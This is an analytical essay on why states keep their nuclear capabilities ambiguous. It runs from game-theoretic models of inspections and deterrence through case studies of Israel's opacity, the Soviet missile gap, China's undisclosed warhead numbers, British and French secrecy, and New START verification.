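This disagreement makes the opening message useful. In the model's third, mixed equilibrium, the message is either tough, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or conciliatory. At a normalized cost of 0.42, only opportunists with gains between about 0.52 and 1.01 send the tough message. A small power that hears the tough message knows the sender will attack it if it turns out to be unarmed, so it always tries to arm and admits inspectors if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, a normal state tries to arm only 43% of the time and never admits inspectors.

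Every type of big power does at least as well here as under full disclosure, because any of them could send the tough message and get the full-disclosure outcome. Hawks also send the conciliatory message, because they intend to attack anyway and would rather find the target unarmed. That message can therefore reassure a small power only if hawks are scarce relative to doves. In the example there are 9 hawks for every 50 doves, so hawks make up 15% of the two groups. The equilibrium exists because this share is below the normalized cost of 42%. Baliga and Sjöström expect hawks to be rare when the weapons are nuclear, because few governments would attack a state that already had them.

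They compare the tough message to insisting that a state sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they are right, a demand for inspections can lead a state to arm. But in the model this happens because only would-be attackers make the demand. Most governments support the treaty, including many with no intention of attacking anyone, so a state can infer little about another government's motives from a request to sign it.

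### Testing the assumptions

Baliga and Sjöström assume that the big power cannot make a binding promise to spare a small power that proves it is unarmed. If it could, a normal small power would have no use for weapons, and a crazy one would not arm because it would stand out too much as the only armed type. The small power's expected loss would fall from 4.60 to zero. Big powers with gains below 1.02, about six in ten, would also do better than under ambiguity. In the model, ambiguity is a substitute for such a promise, but a poor one for the small power, which still faces a 46% chance of attack. The argument for ambiguity is much weaker where governments can make credible security guarantees.

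Dealing with many small powers over many years might make such a promise believable, because a government that attacked a state soon after inspectors had cleared it would find other states less willing to disarm. But Baliga and Sjöström model a single encounter between two players. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), an account of a Columbia University seminar at which Sjöström presented the paper, notes that this excludes two common explanations of ambiguity, that leaders are building a reputation and that they are balancing several threats at home and abroad. The model also leaves out the time that weapons take to build. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a state partway through a program may be more exposed than one that has not started or has finished.

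If the model included a second big power, the small power would have to choose one policy for two audiences, as Iraq did with Iran and the United States. Baliga and Sjöström expect that a dovish big power would prefer ambiguity and an opportunistic one would want inspections, but they leave the analysis to later work.

The model assumes perfect inspectors, which makes inspections look more dangerous for unarmed states than they usually are. Real inspectors can miss weapons, so an attacker still has some reason to hesitate when they find none. An unarmed state that admits them therefore keeps part of its protection and has less need to arm. Inspectors can also err the other way, by failing to confirm that old weapons are gone. Either kind of error makes full disclosure and full ambiguity less different in practice than in the model.

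Abbink (2019) offers some experimental evidence on whether uncertainty deters attacks. In each round of a laboratory game, two players could buy weapons, and the one with more could pay to strike the other, destroying nearly all of the victim's ability to earn and to hit back. Deterrence was stronger when players could not observe each other's stocks, which supports the idea that attackers hesitate under uncertainty. The experiment is weaker evidence for the rest of Baliga and Sjöström's argument, because it imposed the secrecy and so did not show whether well-armed players would have chosen to stay silent.

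### Attackers who fear the weapon

Benson and Wen consider a big power that, unlike Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist, gains nothing from attacking a state it knows is unarmed. It worries about "motivated" states, which value nuclear weapons for their own sake, and it can attack a state or pay it to disarm verifiably.

Doubt can prevent an attack in this case, as another set of invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the big power loses 4 by attacking an armed state, 2 by attacking an unarmed one, and 8 by living with an armed motivated state. One state in four is motivated, and without inspections only those states arm. The big power then loses 8 × 0.25 = 2 on average if it holds back and 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 if it attacks, so it holds back. Inspections would let it identify the armed states. It would lose 8 by leaving one of them alone and 4 by attacking it, so it would attack.

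In Benson and Wen's model, doubt about whether a state has armed protects only the motivated state that has done so, since an unarmed state would be safe even if everyone knew the truth. The big power gains nothing from the doubt. Inspections would show it whom to attack, but the threat of attack would lead some normal states to arm as well, which exactly cancels the benefit. Only the motivated state is better off under ambiguity, and only if a weapon is worth its cost even when it brings on a war and is worth still more to its owner in peace. If the weapon were not worth its cost in a war, the threat of attack would keep every inspected state from arming, and the big power would prefer inspections. Benson and Wen think that few countries meet both conditions. Their candidate is India, which before its 1998 nuclear tests had two nuclear-armed rivals, a large stock of weapons material and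 a strong wish for the status of a nuclear power.

They also test whether doubt helps a state extract payments. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, had found that a big power might pay an ambiguous state to disarm. They gave the example of North Korea, which received a substantial US offer in 1994 while its intentions were unclear. That model had no inspections. When they added them in 2012, the big power always paid in cases where it had previously paid only sometimes, because it could now see what it was paying for. At least in their model, then, wanting concessions is a poor reason to refuse inspectors.

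Jelnov and colleagues also assume that the strong state attacks only to destroy a weapon, but they replace perfect inspectors with a spy service of known accuracy. In their numerical example, the service is right 80% of the time, and nine weak states in ten would never open their facilities. The weak state builds a bomb 74% of the time, and the strong state attacks 73% of the time. When a closed state has built nothing and the intelligence correctly indicates this, the strong state still attacks in 37.5% of cases, because it knows the service could easily have missed a bomb.

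If the service is instead right 95% of the time, the chance of a bomb falls to about 6% and the chance of attack to about 9%. The weak state builds less often because it expects to be caught, so the strong state has less reason to act on a doubtful report. Both sides gain from better intelligence, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that a weak state might even leak information about itself to improve its enemy's spying. Baliga and Sjöström reach almost the opposite result, in which keeping the big power ignorant reduces arming.

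Baliga and Sjöström's big power also fears weapons, but they assume it is still more inclined, on average, to attack an unarmed state than an armed one. In the example, this assumption holds only while the big power puts the chance that a small power is crazy below about 56%. Above that, the average loss from leaving an armed state alone exceeds the extra loss from attacking it, so the suspicion of being armed that protected an unarmed state becomes a reason to attack it.

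## Israel: a nuclear arsenal neither confirmed nor denied

Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons, but for some sixty years its governments have neither confirmed nor denied it. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that Israel had around 90 warheads in January 2026. Israeli officials say only that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Declassified US documents show how Washington came to accept that position, and why a state might stay silent about weapons that few people doubt it has.

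### Dimona and the American visits

Israel began secretly building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958 with French help. In early 1960 an American diplomat saw the site from an Israeli helicopter and asked what it was. His escort from Israel's Finance Ministry said it was a textile factory. According to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026), Israeli officials still use the phrase "textile factory" when they want to hint at the country's nuclear weapons, as Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did in a speech in July 2026.

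US intelligence identified the reactor at Dimona in December 1960. President John F. Kennedy feared a world of 20 to 30 nuclear states, and his officials doubted that they could restrain West Germany if they could not restrain a country as small and friendly as Israel. But the United States had never formally guaranteed Israel's security, which made it awkward to deny Israel a weapon of last resort. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, settled for annual visits to Dimona by American experts.

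These visits were a poor form of verification. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary cited by CNN, officials walled off the elevator to an underground plutonium plant before the Americans arrived. The July 1969 team could not make a full examination. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show that some of the team also blamed Washington, which they thought was not prepared to support a real inspection. The Israelis may never have thought they had agreed to one. A Hebrew note from September 1963 includes the line "We did not commit to inspection," though Rabinowitz, who discusses it in *The Secret Handwritten Memos behind Israel's Nuclear Project*, warns that nobody can authenticate it. The visits were still useful to Israel. When US officials challenged its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, about the nuclear program in 1969, he cited the visits as proof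 that Washington already had a close look at it.

### The 1969 review and the Nixon-Meir meeting

Israel could build a nuclear bomb by late 1966 but did not test one. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defense, was negotiating the sale of Phantom jets to Israel and tried to get Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return. He and Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, disagreed about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. Warnke thought a country did so by possessing them, while Rabin said it would have to test them and declare them publicly. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), which recounts the talks from declassified papers, reports that Rabin's answer convinced Warnke that Israel already had the bomb.

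Richard Nixon became president two months later. In April 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), a secret review of the Israeli program. The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and privately promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to apply pressure sooner. The National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* quotes Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard's warning that failing to use American leverage would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

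Nixon decided not to use the Phantoms as leverage, so Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, had little to threaten Rabin with when they met him on July 29. They asked whether Israel would sign the treaty, whether "non-introduction" meant that it would not possess nuclear weapons, and whether it would hold back its Jericho missile. Rabin gave no answers and suggested leaving the matter to Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir.

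Nixon and Meir met alone on September 26. In a memo of October 7, Kissinger wrote that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and undertake no test program. This was close to Rabin's definition. Rabin now promised that Israel would not become "a nuclear power". When Kissinger asked how a country could possess nuclear weapons without being a nuclear power, Rabin said only that his government preferred that wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the promise because it resembled the treaty's language and would give the administration a recorded reason to stop pressing Israel.

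In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and in June a State Department officer was still trying to schedule the next one.

The State Department was also guarded with Congress. US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint 1974 estimate that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. A year later, when a congressman asked what the State Department knew, its officials would not go as far as the CIA, even in a classified hearing. They feared that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact" and cause political damage in the Middle East and among US allies.

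### What the documents leave out

Nobody has found a record of the Nixon-Meir meeting. Nixon told the US ambassador to Israel that he had dictated one, but when asked for the record, Kissinger wrote that he had never seen it. Cohen and Burr call their reconstruction of the conversation informed speculation. They think that Meir probably acknowledged the weapons and that Nixon agreed to tolerate them as long as Israel kept them out of sight.

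The evidence for such a bargain is indirect but fairly strong. Kissinger's memos describe what Nixon asked for, Rabin cited the meeting when he refused the treaty, and American pressure then stopped. One of the Hebrew notes, apparently written by an Israeli minister in 1970, mentions "the agreement we have with the President". The papers do not show how binding the understanding was. Nixon may have agreed to tolerate the arsenal in exchange for a promise of silence, or he may have dropped a demand that he had never wanted to enforce. An Israeli announcement would break a commitment to the United States only in the first case.

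The intelligence that alarmed the Pentagon in 1969 is also still secret. Israel keeps its atomic energy commission's archives sealed. In an essay for the National Security Archive, Cohen writes that when war broke out in 1973, the commission's head ordered staff to stop communicating in writing. He says the US government releases almost nothing that would imply it knows Israel is a nuclear state. He therefore describes opacity, or *amimut* in Hebrew, as a joint policy of the two countries.

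### Withholding acknowledgement

Hardly anyone doubts that Israel has nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq's rivals were unsure whether it had banned weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the Sunday Times detailed evidence of the program, including photographs of weapon components. In December 2006 Robert Gates, about to become US defense secretary, told the Senate that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers and named Israel as one. Six days later the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, included Israel in a similar list on German television.

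In June 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told a House hearing that Israel had never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but that "most of the world assesses that they do". The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel's Nuclear Weapons* reports that he offered to discuss the subject in a closed session. His objection was therefore to official confirmation in public.

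Israel keeps the yields of its weapons and the conditions under which it would use them largely secret. The size of its arsenal is also uncertain. SIPRI's 2024 estimate was about 90 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda noted in *Israeli nuclear forces* that some analysts put the figure as high as 300. Israel could admit that it has the bomb without revealing these details, so keeping them secret does not explain why it refuses to.

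A better explanation is that an admission would add little to deterrence. The attacker described earlier gains 4 by attacking an unarmed target and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. If it is already 95% sure that Israel is armed, it expects to lose 5.5 by attacking. Official confirmation would raise the expected loss to 6, but the attacker would hold back either way. Proof is valuable to a strong state when its rivals are undecided, but leaks and intelligence reports persuaded Israel's rivals long ago.

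Confirmation could, however, force other governments to act. US officials can privately believe that Israel has nuclear weapons without deciding whether nonproliferation law requires them to punish it. An Arab government can share that belief without having to explain to its public why it has no bomb of its own. An Israeli announcement would make both positions harder to maintain. Kissinger recognized this in a 1969 memo to Nixon, which he may never have sent. He wrote that the real American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of the weapons from becoming "an established international fact".

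This gives Israel a reason to stay silent even though it has the arsenal its rivals fear. It also explains why outsiders do not take the silence for weakness. An unarmed country could also refuse to comment, but it could not copy the evidence from the reactor, Vanunu's photographs and decades of US intelligence assessments. Israel's silence therefore does not hide it among unarmed states, as armed states' silence does in Baliga and Sjöström's model, and does not protect those states.

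### Has it worked?

Defenders of opacity argue that it has deterred attack while helping Israel avoid a breach with Washington and reducing the pressure on Arab states to build their own nuclear weapons.

The best-supported benefit of ambiguity is in Israel's relations with Washington. The United States stopped pressing Israel about its nuclear program in 1970 and has given it large amounts of military aid since. CNN reports that acknowledgement might trigger economic sanctions or arms embargoes meant for countries that seek the bomb, but Congress can waive such penalties, as it did for India. Olmert's remark brought no such penalties, although he went beyond the usual formula and, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, in effect confirmed the weapons. His aides denied that he had confirmed anything, which gave other governments a reason not to respond. This single slip is weak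 evidence about what a formal declaration would do.

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. In October 1973, three years after the New York Times had reported on Israel's nuclear capability, Egypt and Syria attacked the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. They did not try to conquer Israel itself. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have limited their aims, but Egyptian troops would also have lost the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles by advancing too far. In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical and biological ones. Israel's arsenal may explain this restraint, but so may the threat of American retaliation or Saddam's wish to keep those weapons in reserve to protect Baghdad. Suspected nuclear weapons did not prevent either conventional attack, and it is unclear whether declared ones would have.

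No Arab state has built a nuclear weapon, which fits the claim that Israel's silence reduced the pressure on them to do so. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement might push other countries in the region to follow. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did, yet the Saudis have lived near Israel's arsenal for decades without building one. But Iraq had come close by 1991, and Israel itself bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Force therefore explains part of why no Arab state has the bomb, though the costs of a program and the influence of the superpowers probably explain more.

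Iran is the hardest case for the claim. If a state responds to what it believes rather than what its rival admits, opacity cannot stop it from seeking a bomb. Gates cited Israel's arsenal as part of the reason for Iran's interest in nuclear weapons. Anthony Cordesman, a Washington defense analyst, told Congress in 2015 that Iran's leaders could see a well-developed Israeli nuclear missile force. Both men were Americans interpreting Iran's motives, and Iran would have had other reasons to want a bomb, including American forces in the Gulf and its war with Iraq.

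### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel remained silent about its arsenal when it attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, and again after it and the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran answered both attacks with missiles, and in 2026 it aimed some at Dimona. A photograph in The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) shows a kindergarten in the town damaged by one strike. Iran was therefore willing to fire at the best-known site of an arsenal that its leaders surely believed existed. This is a clear limit on what Israel's weapons deter, but Iran was retaliating for an attack already under way, and few theorists expect nuclear weapons to prevent such retaliation.

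The wars have done more to weaken opacity in Washington. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a House committee that he could not answer a question about Israel's nuclear capabilities. In May, 30 Democratic members of Congress objected, in a letter published by Rep. Joaquin Castro's office (2026), that American troops were fighting beside a country whose nuclear weapons their government would not discuss. They asked whether Israel had told the administration when it might use those weapons, and what would happen if Iran struck Dimona again. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy.

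The letter raises a problem that barely existed in 1969. When the United States was only Israel's supplier, it could get by without asking about Israel's plans. As a partner in a war, it needs to know what might lead Israel to use a nuclear weapon. The two governments could share their plans in secret, without public acknowledgement, but Congress has no way to tell whether they have.

Opacity may also be losing some of its value to Israel. In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States might end its nearly $4 billion in annual military aid because Israel no longer needed it. If the aid ends, Israel will have less to lose by acknowledging its arsenal, though nothing so far suggests that it will do so. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, also put the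 arsenal at 90 warheads in November, the same figure as in 2021. Israel has stepped up construction at Dimona without disclosing its purpose. Kristensen and Korda think that the new building could be a reactor to replace the old one.

### The case for openness

The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman made the classic argument for open deterrence in his 1982 book *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence*. He thought a declared arsenal would deter Arab attacks more reliably than a rumored one, and that Israel could then safely give up the territories it captured in 1967. Openness would also let Israel explain what would provoke a nuclear response. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, proposed a more limited change in June 2026, a gradual move to "selective nuclear disclosure" to strengthen deterrence against Iran.

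Israel's enemies have little doubt that its nuclear weapons exist, so simply declaring them would gain little. They are mainly uncertain about when Israel would use them. Most information about that can't be verified, and a stated threshold might invite attacks just below it. This weakens both proposals, which assume that disclosure could settle something Israel's enemies doubt. Feldman's argument is stronger if a public doctrine makes it harder for Israeli leaders to back down, but such a doctrine would also make it harder for them to show restraint.

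In 2006 Cohen and Burr called total secrecy outdated and harmful to liberal democracy, and urged Israel to tell the truth about its arsenal. Citizens cannot judge a policy their government will not admit to. Even ministers may have known too little to judge it. In another of the unauthenticated notes, the writer, apparently the finance minister of the 1960s, asks a colleague whether they would have voted for Dimona had they known it would cost $340 million.

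Defenders can fairly reply that legislators could, in principle, oversee the arsenal in closed sessions without any public announcement. Rubio's offer was of this kind. But in 1975 the State Department withheld its view from Congress even behind closed doors, which suggests that a taboo on acknowledgement tends to spread. Kissinger and Nixon had already kept their own officials ignorant of what they had decided. Cohen's charge therefore holds against the policy as governments have practiced it, but it is less convincing as an argument that oversight requires a public declaration.

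Opacity also damages the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States demands openness from others while helping Israel avoid it. Castro and his colleagues argue that this makes a coherent policy toward Iran and Saudi Arabia impossible. Cohen and Burr add that governments cannot properly discuss a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, or a place for Israel in an updated treaty system, while Israel's arsenal is officially unacknowledged.

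Kroenig responds that a declaration might do more harm by starting an arms race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also could not recognize Israel as a nuclear-weapon state, because it reserves that status for states that exploded a device before 1967. Openness about the arsenal would end the double standard in US statements, but the unequal treatment would remain unless Israel disarmed or other countries agreed to an exception.

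### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan show what can happen when states end their opacity. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful, and by the 1990s both countries were widely thought capable of building weapons. In May 1998 India tested again and declared itself a nuclear power, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The speed of Pakistan's response supports Kroenig's warning, although Pakistan already had the capability and did not need to start a program.

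The United States imposed sanctions on both countries but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which cleared the way for civil nuclear trade with India. Cohen and Burr considered that deal problematic but preferred it to the arrangement with Israel, because Washington was at least dealing openly with India's weapons. The episode suggests penalties for disclosure may be temporary for a country that Washington wants as a friend.

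Declared nuclear arsenals have not kept India and Pakistan from fighting. They fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, and in May 2025 they had their most serious armed conflict in decades, in which India struck Pakistani bases thought to have nuclear missions. Both sides took care to keep the fighting conventional. Israel's experience when it was attacked in 1973 and 1991 was broadly similar, so it is doubtful that declaring its arsenal would have prevented those attacks.

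India's motives also differed from Israel's. Its leaders wanted recognition as a great power, which a state cannot gain from a weapon it refuses to admit having. Baliga and Sjöström expected that states with this kind of motive would not remain ambiguous. Israel's leaders wanted the weapon as insurance and needed American goodwill more than status, so they had much less reason to announce it.

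## Hidden warhead numbers: the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France

The Soviet Union, China, Britain and France, unlike Israel, admitted long ago that they had nuclear weapons, but each has at some time left its rivals to guess how many. Uncertainty about numbers can make a rival more careful, because it cannot be sure of destroying or intercepting every weapon. The uncertainty can also lead a rival to assume the worst and build more weapons of its own.

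### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted of a large missile force. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled objecting that the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

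This was a bluff, and it depended on secrecy. American analysts had no count of Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. U-2 spy planes found no such force, but they had photographed only part of the country. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

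In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, less than 1% of the earlier forecast.

By then Kennedy had sped up the building of missile submarines and expanded the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. In 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech that year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

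McNamara's remark is good evidence that exaggerated fear contributed to the build-up, but he had a reason to prefer this explanation to one that blamed pressure from Congress and the armed services. The United States also built most of these missiles after satellite images had disproved the missile gap, although the images could not show what Moscow planned to build next.

The bluff also hurt the Soviet Union. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. Many historians think this exposure was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

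### China and the missiles an attacker might miss

China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and has never published the size of its arsenal. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), by Wu Riqiang, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, explains how this secrecy might protect the country. Wu argues that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon before China retaliates. A small doubt may be enough to deter an attack. Wu cites Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, who reckoned that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

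According to Wu, a state can make retaliation certain by building a very large arsenal, always keeping at least one quiet submarine at sea, keeping missiles ready to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or keeping mobile missiles constantly on the move. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and in peacetime it kept its mobile missiles in underground bases and most of its warheads somewhere else. It relied on tunnels, camouflage and having enough warning to disperse the missiles. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modeled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" each time.

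An example with invented numbers shows why an attacker might still hold back. Suppose it has located 20 Chinese missiles and can destroy all of them. It values a completely successful strike at 5, and a strike after which a surviving missile hits one of its cities at −100. If *q* is the chance that it has missed a missile, its expected gain is 5(1 − *q*) − 100*q*. This is positive only when *q* is below about 0.048, so a 5% chance of having missed one is enough to deter it.

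Suppose China announces its total. If the attacker believed a figure of 20, it would know it had found every missile and could strike, but if it believed 22, it would know two remained and would hold back. A China with 22 missiles therefore seems to have a good reason to announce its total, which is how unraveling begins. But a China with 20 would also claim 22, so the announcement alone would convince nobody. To prove the figure, China would have to let inspectors count the missiles, and they would then know where the other two were. The transparency-security trade-off thus gives a small nuclear power a reason to stay silent even when it has more weapons than its rivals have found.

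Doubt did not always protect China. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened it with nuclear attack. Wu concludes that uncertainty deters only if it is high enough, and that Washington and Moscow began to believe China could retaliate only in the 1970s, after it had deployed the mobile DF-3 missile. China's own leaders were not confident of this until the mid-1980s. If these dates are right, China's rivals believed for roughly a decade in an ability that its leaders doubted. Wu argues that foreign governments usually cannot tell whether a deployed missile works, so they assume that it does. This closely fits deterrence by doubt, although nobody knows whether either superpower would have attacked if it had known the truth.

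China is open about some military matters. In a volume from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, Wu writes that it parades missiles, publishes policy papers and has received US defense secretaries at the headquarters of its missile force. Some information also gets out by accident. In 2014 a provincial environmental office mentioned an unannounced missile, the DF-41, in a progress report on its website, which soon went offline.

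Even so, the lack of a published total has left room for wild estimates. Around 2011, Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor, and Viktor Yesin, a Russian general, argued that China had thousands of warheads. Wu checked this against estimates that China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of uranium per warhead, that is enough for 450 to 640 warheads. Allowing for material held in reserve, Wu put the arsenal at 200 to 300.

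China's nuclear arsenal has grown a great deal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and that it has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States. The launchers themselves are no longer hidden. In 2021 independent researchers found three large fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite images. The contents of the silos remain uncertain. The US Defense Department judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them, but Kristensen and Korda say it is unconfirmed whether any carry nuclear warheads, even during exercises.

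The United States has responded by planning for the worst. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), advocates of a larger US arsenal cite China's new deployments when they call for putting more warheads on existing missiles, returning empty launchers to service and adding new shorter-range weapons. Yet even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as the United States. In *No Losers*, Perkovich explains that American officials want to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and defeat both if deterrence fails. He argues that each of the three countries tends to assume the worst when no agreement restrains the others.

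This resembles the missile gap, but the United States is now reacting to growth that it can see. A published total might discredit the highest estimates, but the new silos would still be alarming. American plans may also have helped cause the growth. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate could put it under strong pressure to expand its forces. If so, China is building because it no longer trusts that an attacker's uncertainty about its forces will protect it.

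### Britain and France stop publishing

Until 2021 Britain published much about its nuclear arsenal. It had set a ceiling of 225 warheads and planned to lower it to 180 by the mid-2020s. *Going Ballistic*, from the London defense institute RUSI, lists its other public limits as 120 operational warheads and, on each submarine, 40 warheads and eight missiles. In March 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures for operational warheads and deployed warheads and missiles. The foreign ministry stressed on its blog that 260 was neither a target nor the actual stockpile (FCDO 2021). The government reaffirmed the policy in its 2025 defense review.

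The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* gives three reasons for the change. Ambiguity is meant to complicate an aggressor's calculations, make a state seeking a first-strike advantage less likely to use nuclear weapons, and contribute to stability. The second reason is weak in Britain's case because Britain always has at least one submarine on patrol, so an attacker could not disarm it even with an exact warhead count.

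Secrecy about warhead numbers matters more when the adversary is building missile defenses. Under the old limits, Russia could plan to face at most 40 warheads from the submarine on patrol, but now it has no official maximum to plan around. This fits the Arms Control Association's report that Ben Wallace, then the defense secretary, cited Russian investment in missile defense as a reason for raising the ceiling.

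BASIC, a British think tank that works on disarmament, has a less flattering explanation, calling the change a "veil of secrecy" that allows later shifts in policy without publicity. Both explanations may be right, since hiding a figure from Moscow also hides it from voters. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a guide for members of Parliament that the government published in August 2026, gives warhead numbers for Russia (over 4,000) and China (around 600) but none for Britain. It still describes the British stockpile as the smallest of any recognized nuclear-weapon state.

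France followed on March 2, 2026, when Macron announced at the Île Longue submarine base that he had ordered more warheads and that France would no longer give figures (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). Since 2008, French presidents had put the arsenal at no more than about 300 warheads, and France had also reported on its forces to other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Macron justified the increase by citing rivals' improving defenses, the emergence of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries would act together, and the risks of proliferation. His only stated reason for withholding the figures was to cut short any speculation.

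That reason is puzzling, because outsiders have more to speculate about when a government publishes nothing. Macron may have wanted to avoid a public argument over whether a given number was too high or too low. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) both interpret the silence as an attempt to make adversaries less certain. The CSIS paper describes the increase as the first since 1992, after a fall from more than 540 warheads to about 290.

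In *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, Fayet (2026) is more doubtful. She accepts that announcing an increase without its size can unsettle an adversary and leave France more room in future arms control talks. But she also expects criticism from allies, abolition campaigners and treaty members who already think the nuclear powers do too little to disarm. By continuing to publish its warhead numbers, France could have kept a moral advantage over more secretive states and pressed them to be open. In its brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the Ministère des Armées (defense ministry) maintains that France still practices "adequate transparency" about its doctrine, organization, capabilities and modernization plans.

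Macron also offered European allies a closer connection to the French deterrent, including a part in its exercises, and CSIS thinks he wanted a larger arsenal partly to reassure them. Healey's rule suggests that doubt about French numbers might help to deter Russia but does little to reassure Poland. France can reduce this problem by telling its allies more in private, and it plans regular consultations with eight countries, but the speech does not commit it to sharing warhead numbers with any of them.

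### What New START made visible

The United States and Russia, whose arsenals are by far the largest, were more open with each other than China, Britain or France ever was with a rival. From 2011 the New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year they exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, and notified each other of changes in between. Each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. In September 2022 Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States reported 1,420.

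The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or on shorter-range weapons. Those warheads make up most of the Russian stockpile, which Kristensen and Korda estimate at about 4,400.

China believed that disclosing the location of its silos would weaken its deterrent. The United States and Russia did not have this reason to hide theirs, because each had too many weapons, including some on submarines, for the other to destroy them all, even if it knew where the silos were. Satellites could see the silos anyway, and the treaties barred both countries from obstructing the satellites. Wu notes that under START I, New START's predecessor, the two governments even exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their bases, and that by 2013 anyone could find their silos on Google Earth.

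Openness also gave each side the reliable count it wanted of the other's forces. Perkovich quotes a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that he was under great pressure to build missile defenses and more offensive weapons. He warned that if he did, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to do the same, and both would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. The letter began the process that led to the first treaties limiting the two arsenals. Such limits need verification, because a government that cannot count its rival's missiles has little reason to stop building its own.

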